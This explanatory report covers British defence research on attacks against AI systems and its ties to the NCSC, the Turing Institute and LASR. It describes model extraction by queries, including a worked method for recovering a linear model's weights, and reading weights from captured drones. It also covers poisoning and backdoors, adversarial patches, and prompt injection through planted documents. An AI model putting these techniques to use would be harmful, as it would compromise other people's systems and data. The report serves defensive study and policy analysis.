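If a model is simple enough, a thief can work out its weights exactly from its outputs. A linear model, like the vehicle classifier described earlier, has *n* weights plus a constant called the bias. When every input is zero, the output is the bias. The thief then sets one input to 1, leaves the others at zero and subtracts the bias from the output to get that input's weight. Repeating this for each input recovers the whole model from *n* + 1 outputs. For example, if a model with two inputs outputs 1 for (0, 0), 4 for (1, 0) and −1 for (0, 1), its bias is 1 and its weights are 3 and −2.

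The vehicle classifier takes 10,000 pixels as input, so 10,001 answers would be enough to copy it, provided the thief can see the score in each answer. An answer of only "vehicle" or "not vehicle" reveals much less.

Neural networks are too complicated for this method, so thieves usually train a copy instead. *ML-Doctor* (2021), a study of attacks that extract information from models, describes a version in which the attacker knows the target network's design. The attacker records the probability that the target assigns to each possible label, and trains the copy to match those probabilities. The copy's weights may be quite different from the target's, but it can perform almost as well.

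A model that explains its answers may reveal more to an attacker. In another DAIS ITA project, researchers at IBM and the University of California, Los Angeles used a model's explanations to attack it with fewer queries. They also proposed a defence based on differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise to limit what the explanations reveal. Researchers at City, University of London later studied a similar question about explanations of image recognition in a project for Dstl.

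There appears to be no public paper on model extraction that credits Dstl funding. Dstl may still have paid for unpublished work.

### What an enemy could take from a captured drone

An enemy on the ground cannot normally see the output of a drone's model, so theft by query is a bigger danger for an online service than for a system like ANVIL. However, an enemy who captures a drone carrying the model can try to copy the model's files without sending any queries.

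Encryption helps, but the processor has to decrypt the weights to use them, so a skilled captor can look for the key or read the weights from memory while the model is running. If that fails, the captor can still show the working drone as many pictures as they like and train an imitation model on its outputs. In a warning about critical infrastructure, LASR has said that models built into hardware are vulnerable to physical access, firmware tampering, and extraction. A drone that crashes behind enemy lines is even more exposed.

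Every other drone with the same model is then at risk too. Retraining would make the stolen copy out of date, but a new model trained on mostly the same images would probably share many of the old one's weaknesses.

### What the Turing still wanted to know

DARe, the Dstl-funded centre at the Alan Turing Institute, was still surveying the field when it sought outside experts for a report on model vulnerabilities in defence. The Institute intended the report to help DARe choose its next research topics, and also wanted the experts to start a toolbox of techniques and a list of open-source software for defending models. It does not appear to have published the report. Another DARe call, which closed in October 2024, sought a similar report on AI in satellites and a short follow-on project to tackle at least one of the problems the report identified.

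The Alan Turing Institute's *Defence & Security Grand Challenge* goes into much more detail, but does not name Dstl. This call for university research on AI security had a September 2024 deadline and offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The Institute preferred mathematical analysis to experiments, and encouraged applicants to report approaches that did not work.

The Institute asked how to remove poisoned samples before training or a backdoor afterwards, and how much data an attacker would need to control to poison future models. Souly and colleagues partly answered the second question a year later, for a few simple behaviours. Removing poisoned samples or backdoors is difficult because a well-made poisoned sample looks ordinary and the defender doesn't know what the trigger is.

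Defenders have the same difficulty with **tampering**, where someone alters the weights of a finished model. The Institute asked whether a defender could detect this from the model's behaviour alone. Trying out triggers will not work, because even a black-and-white patch of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰.

A buyer could instead check a model's **provenance**, meaning where it came from and what its makers did to it. But legitimate fine-tuning and planting a backdoor both change the weights, and in 2024 the Institute was still asking whether they leave different patterns in the file. It also asked how far anyone can verify that a model was trained on the dataset its supplier names. Even clean data and weights may not be enough. The call cites research on backdoors that an attacker inserts later, when software converts the model to run on a particular device.

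The Institute wanted mathematical guarantees against model inversion, in which an attacker recovers a model's training data. Large models memorise some of their training examples, and attackers could already reconstruct data from the weights of simpler models. Nobody knew which designs would reliably prevent this. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it, would protect the data during training but was impractical for large models.

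**Compressed models** are smaller versions of AI models that can run on devices with little memory or power. Engineers make them by rounding the weights, deleting some of them or training a small model to imitate a large one. The evidence on whether rounding makes a model easier or harder to attack was mixed. An attack or defence that works on the full model may fail on the compressed one, and compression might also reveal something about the original model or its training data. An army that tests the full model in a laboratory but uses a compressed version in the field would therefore have to repeat the security tests on the compressed version.

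## How is this research connected to the NCSC and the Laboratory for AI Security Research?

Dstl's research on attacking AI covers much of the same ground as the UK's civilian AI security programmes, but there is little public evidence that it influenced them. The most direct official claim of influence concerns Advai, the company that made adversarial patches for Dstl. Dstl was a partner in LASR when the government launched it in 2024. The NCSC's guidance describes the same attacks that Dstl has studied, but this is weak evidence of influence, since anyone working on AI security has to deal with the same few kinds of attack.

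### The NCSC's principles for machine learning

The NCSC published its principles in August 2022 as advice for people who build or run machine learning systems. It developed them by red teaming a generic machine learning project, from design to decommissioning. It focused on practical measures because many defences in academic papers were imperfect or had never been used outside the laboratory.

This account of the principles' origins does not mention Dstl. For details of the attacks, the NCSC refers readers to Microsoft and MITRE, the American corporation that also worked with DARe on its playbooks. Some of Dstl's research also came too late to be a source. City, University of London won its contract on explainability in the month the principles came out, and Advai's two contracts for attacks on computer vision started later. The DAIS ITA alliance, Advai's earliest DASA projects and the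 first poisoning paper with Imperial College London are early enough to have had some influence.

Much of the NCSC's advice would suit an army. For example, the NCSC warns developers about revealing which public model they started from. Developers often retrain a free model on their own pictures. An attacker who knows which model they used can build a much closer substitute, so an adversarial patch designed using the substitute is more likely to work on the real system.

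The NCSC also advises designers to plan for the model to fail and to limit the damage with other components, such as fixed if-then rules or several models of different designs. A drone's software could, for instance, alert an operator when a vehicle it has followed for several seconds vanishes on open ground. Dstl asked for similar protection in its competition on deceived sensors. The competition opened in 2023, after the NCSC published its advice, so any influence would have run from the NCSC to Dstl.

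The 2024 revision of the NCSC's *Machine learning principles* sorts attacks into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Evasion includes adversarial examples and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. Privacy attacks include model inversion and copying a model through its answers.

The revision also has separate principles on cleaning a model's inputs and on handling incidents. It recommends further reading from the American standards agency NIST and Germany's federal cyber security office. Neither the introduction nor the section on attacks mentions Dstl.

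Both versions of the NCSC's guidance leave out reinforcement learning, because engineers develop those models differently. This is probably the subject on which Dstl had the most to offer, since most of the defending agents in its ARCD programme use reinforcement learning, and the programme funded research on detecting and removing backdoors in them.

### Where military attacks fit in the NCSC's seven classes

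In 2026 the NCSC published a more detailed classification. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, the NCSC matches seven classes of attack to eight goals an attacker might have. Digital Watch lists seven of these goals: scouting a model, making it perform worse, using up its resources, planting hidden behaviour in it, avoiding detection, stealing data and breaking into the wider system.

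Separating classes from goals helps because the same kind of attack can have different purposes. An enemy who poisons ANVIL's training images might want it to fail at everything or only to miss one type of vehicle.

Attacks on military AI fit the seven classes roughly as follows. The boundaries are uncertain because Digital Watch names the classes without defining them.

| NCSC class | Military example | Research with Dstl funding |
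|---|---|---|
| Model characterisation | Sending pictures to a captured drone to work out how its model behaves | DAIS ITA research on attacks that use a model's explanations |
| Model inversion | Recovering images of the vehicles an army has photographed | None known |
| Training data poisoning | Slipping false images into the set that retrains a model | Papers with Imperial College London |
| Malicious model training | Sending harmful updates to a model that allies train together | DAIS ITA research on federated learning |
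| Model input manipulation | Putting an adversarial patch on a truck | Advai's patches |
| Model artifact manipulation | Altering the weights of a finished model | None known |
| Model hardware attacks | Reading the weights from a captured drone's memory | None known |

Model theft does not have its own class of attack. Copying a model through its answers probably counts as characterisation, and reading it from a chip as a hardware attack. Copying an unprotected model file is ordinary theft, which calls for conventional security controls. The NCSC still regards these controls as the foundation because defences specific to machine learning are often immature.

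The NCSC wants more research on hardware attacks and malicious training. Armed forces have an interest in both because enemies capture their equipment and their allies may want to train models together. In 2018, Bhagoji and colleagues published an attack on federated learning, in research the MOD helped pay for. Eight years later, the NCSC still considers research on malicious training underdeveloped.

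Digital Watch's short summary of the paper does not mention Dstl. A short summary would probably leave out acknowledgements, so this is weak evidence about whether Dstl helped.

### Advai's contribution to a Turing framework

DASA officially credits Advai, which DASA and Dstl both funded, with influencing national policy and contributing to the Alan Turing Institute's framework for AI security. It does not name the policy or the framework. The framework could be the red-teaming and blue-teaming playbooks that DARe published with MITRE, but the description fits other work by the Turing equally well.

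DASA also doesn't explain what Advai contributed, and it isn't clear that the contribution drew on the patches. By 2025 Advai was also offering commercial customers benchmarking, automated stress tests, live monitoring and protection against the extraction of private information. It had been an examiner for Defence Cyber Marvel 2024, a competition run by the Army Cyber Association. The company's leaders told DASA that their early research on robustness gave them a "huge advantage" when generative AI took off. If so, the early defence money may have indirectly shaped Advai's later advice, even if the Turing never used a result about patches.

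Advai also connects Dstl with the NCSC, because it has studied image recognition for both. The NCSC sponsored the company's examination of five object detectors. Advai's staff could have used what they learned from one customer in their work for the other, as far as their confidentiality agreements allowed. But DASA does not claim that the NCSC used any of Advai's findings in its guidance.

### Dstl's place in LASR

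The government announced LASR on 25 November 2024 at a NATO conference in London. In *Speech to the NATO Cyber Defence Conference*, Pat McFadden, then Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster (a senior Cabinet Office minister), described it as a laboratory "at the University of Oxford" that would assess AI's impact on national security, with £8.2 million from the government's Integrated Security Fund. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* gives the sum as £8.22 million, with more expected from industry. LASR (2024) quotes the speech in its launch notice but replaces the words about Oxford with an ellipsis, presumably because the laboratory is a partnership of several institutions.

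McFadden did not mention Dstl, but Markson (2024), in *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*, listed it as one of ten partners. The article reported on a joint press release from the Cabinet Office and the Foreign Office. The other government partners were the Foreign Office, the science and technology department, GCHQ, the NCSC and the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The others were the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the innovation company Plexal. Plexal and Sims give the same ten names. All three lists probably come from the press release, so they amount to a single official source.

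Other lists of LASR's partners omit Dstl. Oxford names eight partners, but not Dstl or the AI Safety Institute. Plexal's *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security* lists the Foreign Office, the science department and "intelligence agencies", which covers GCHQ but not Dstl. These omissions do not prove that Dstl left, since LASR often groups its government partners without naming them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists LASR, the NCSC and Dstl separately among its own partners. Dstl and LASR therefore share a partner, but the list does not show that they work together.

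Dstl's role in LASR is unclear. Plexal's *LASR work commences* describes a partnership between government and four research and innovation teams, and LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* describes each team's role. Oxford studies AI security and supply chains, Belfast combines AI with cyber security, the Turing does research for national security and works with other universities, and Plexal deals with industry. The government's job is to help companies turn research into "dual-use" tools, which have both civilian and military uses. Dstl would suit that job because it runs trials with the armed forces and knows what they need. However, LASR does not assign the job to any department or agency.

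The Turing's 2024 call for university research closed two months before LASR's launch and may have been an early step towards it. The call came from the Turing's defence and national security programme, the part of the Institute that works with LASR. Commissioning research from other universities is also close to the role LASR describes for the Turing. But the call does not mention Dstl, so it is stronger evidence of a link between the Turing and LASR than of Dstl's link to either.

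### What LASR has produced

LASR began with LASR Validate, a programme that brought small companies together with researchers and public bodies to test new AI security products on practical problems. LASR set a deadline of 25 February 2025 for the programme (LASR, 2024).

Plexal's *AI Security Challenge* was probably part of the preparations for LASR. Plexal asked companies for ways to prevent model theft and reverse engineering, defend against adversarial attacks, stop the extraction of training data, and protect training from tampering, and promised news of a project "very soon". These topics match the subjects of Dstl's research almost exactly, but almost any list of threats to AI would look similar, and the invitation names neither LASR nor Dstl.

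In 2025 Cisco, the American networking company, became LASR's first technology partner. In *Strengthening AI Security*, Cisco promised to share its expertise and work with the government, universities and small companies in the partnership. LASR's *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security* adds that Cisco, GCHQ and the NCSC will run research and demonstration projects from the North West. These sources don't describe a role for Dstl in this part of LASR.

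Cisco and Plexal then ran a ten-week programme on AI agents, which use software tools and take a series of actions with little supervision. Plexal asked companies to protect the systems through which agents find one another, and to secure agents that look up documents before they answer. An attacker who plants a false document among those an agent consults may control what it does without changing the model's weights, so checking the model alone is not enough.

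LASR's *Plexal and Cisco call on UK SMEs to secure AI supply chain* (2025) announced another opportunity that December, for small and medium-sized UK companies. The AI supply chain includes the models, data and software that a developer takes from other people, any of which could contain a backdoor. LASR offered the companies funding, mentoring from Cisco and a "test harness", a standard set-up for trying out their products.

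LASR's activities in 2026 are harder to establish. LASR's *Advancing knowledge. Driving growth. Securing the future of AI* lists calls on agents and AI infrastructure with March 2026 deadlines, and one on supply chains with a July deadline. But LASR (2025) gives 15 September 2025 as the deadline for its agent programme. LASR may have repeated the programme, or one of the dates may be wrong.

Less output is visible from the academic side. LASR's *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* describes research on supply chains, agents and infrastructure but names no papers. This may be because the work is still at an early stage. Oxford planned to start with ten doctoral students across five departments, and doctorates usually take three or four years, so most of their theses are unlikely to be finished before 2028. Martinez del Rincon and Alouani's project at Belfast studies malicious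 updates, as did the earlier MOD-funded research, but there is no documented link between the two.

### National priorities in late 2026

The government has since turned much of its attention to the most capable AI models and to agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilot projects used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute are also working out how to respond to serious incidents involving agents, because these could spread too fast for the government's usual procedures. Ministers are considering how organisations should report near misses. Dstl was not among the three public bodies that issued the announcement jointly with the Cabinet Office.

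In the same month, the NCSC added a chapter on AI to its research problem book, a collection of questions it wants researchers to tackle. The announcement opens by discussing how the latest models affect cyber attackers and defenders. This opening does not mention Dstl, and there is no evidence so far that Dstl helped choose the questions.

Research on hiding a truck from a drone is of little use to this agenda. Dstl's ARCD programme is more relevant, but most of its agents learned by trial and error in simulated networks, while the newer agents are usually built on large language models. A method for finding a backdoor in a small neural network may also not work on a model thousands of times larger.
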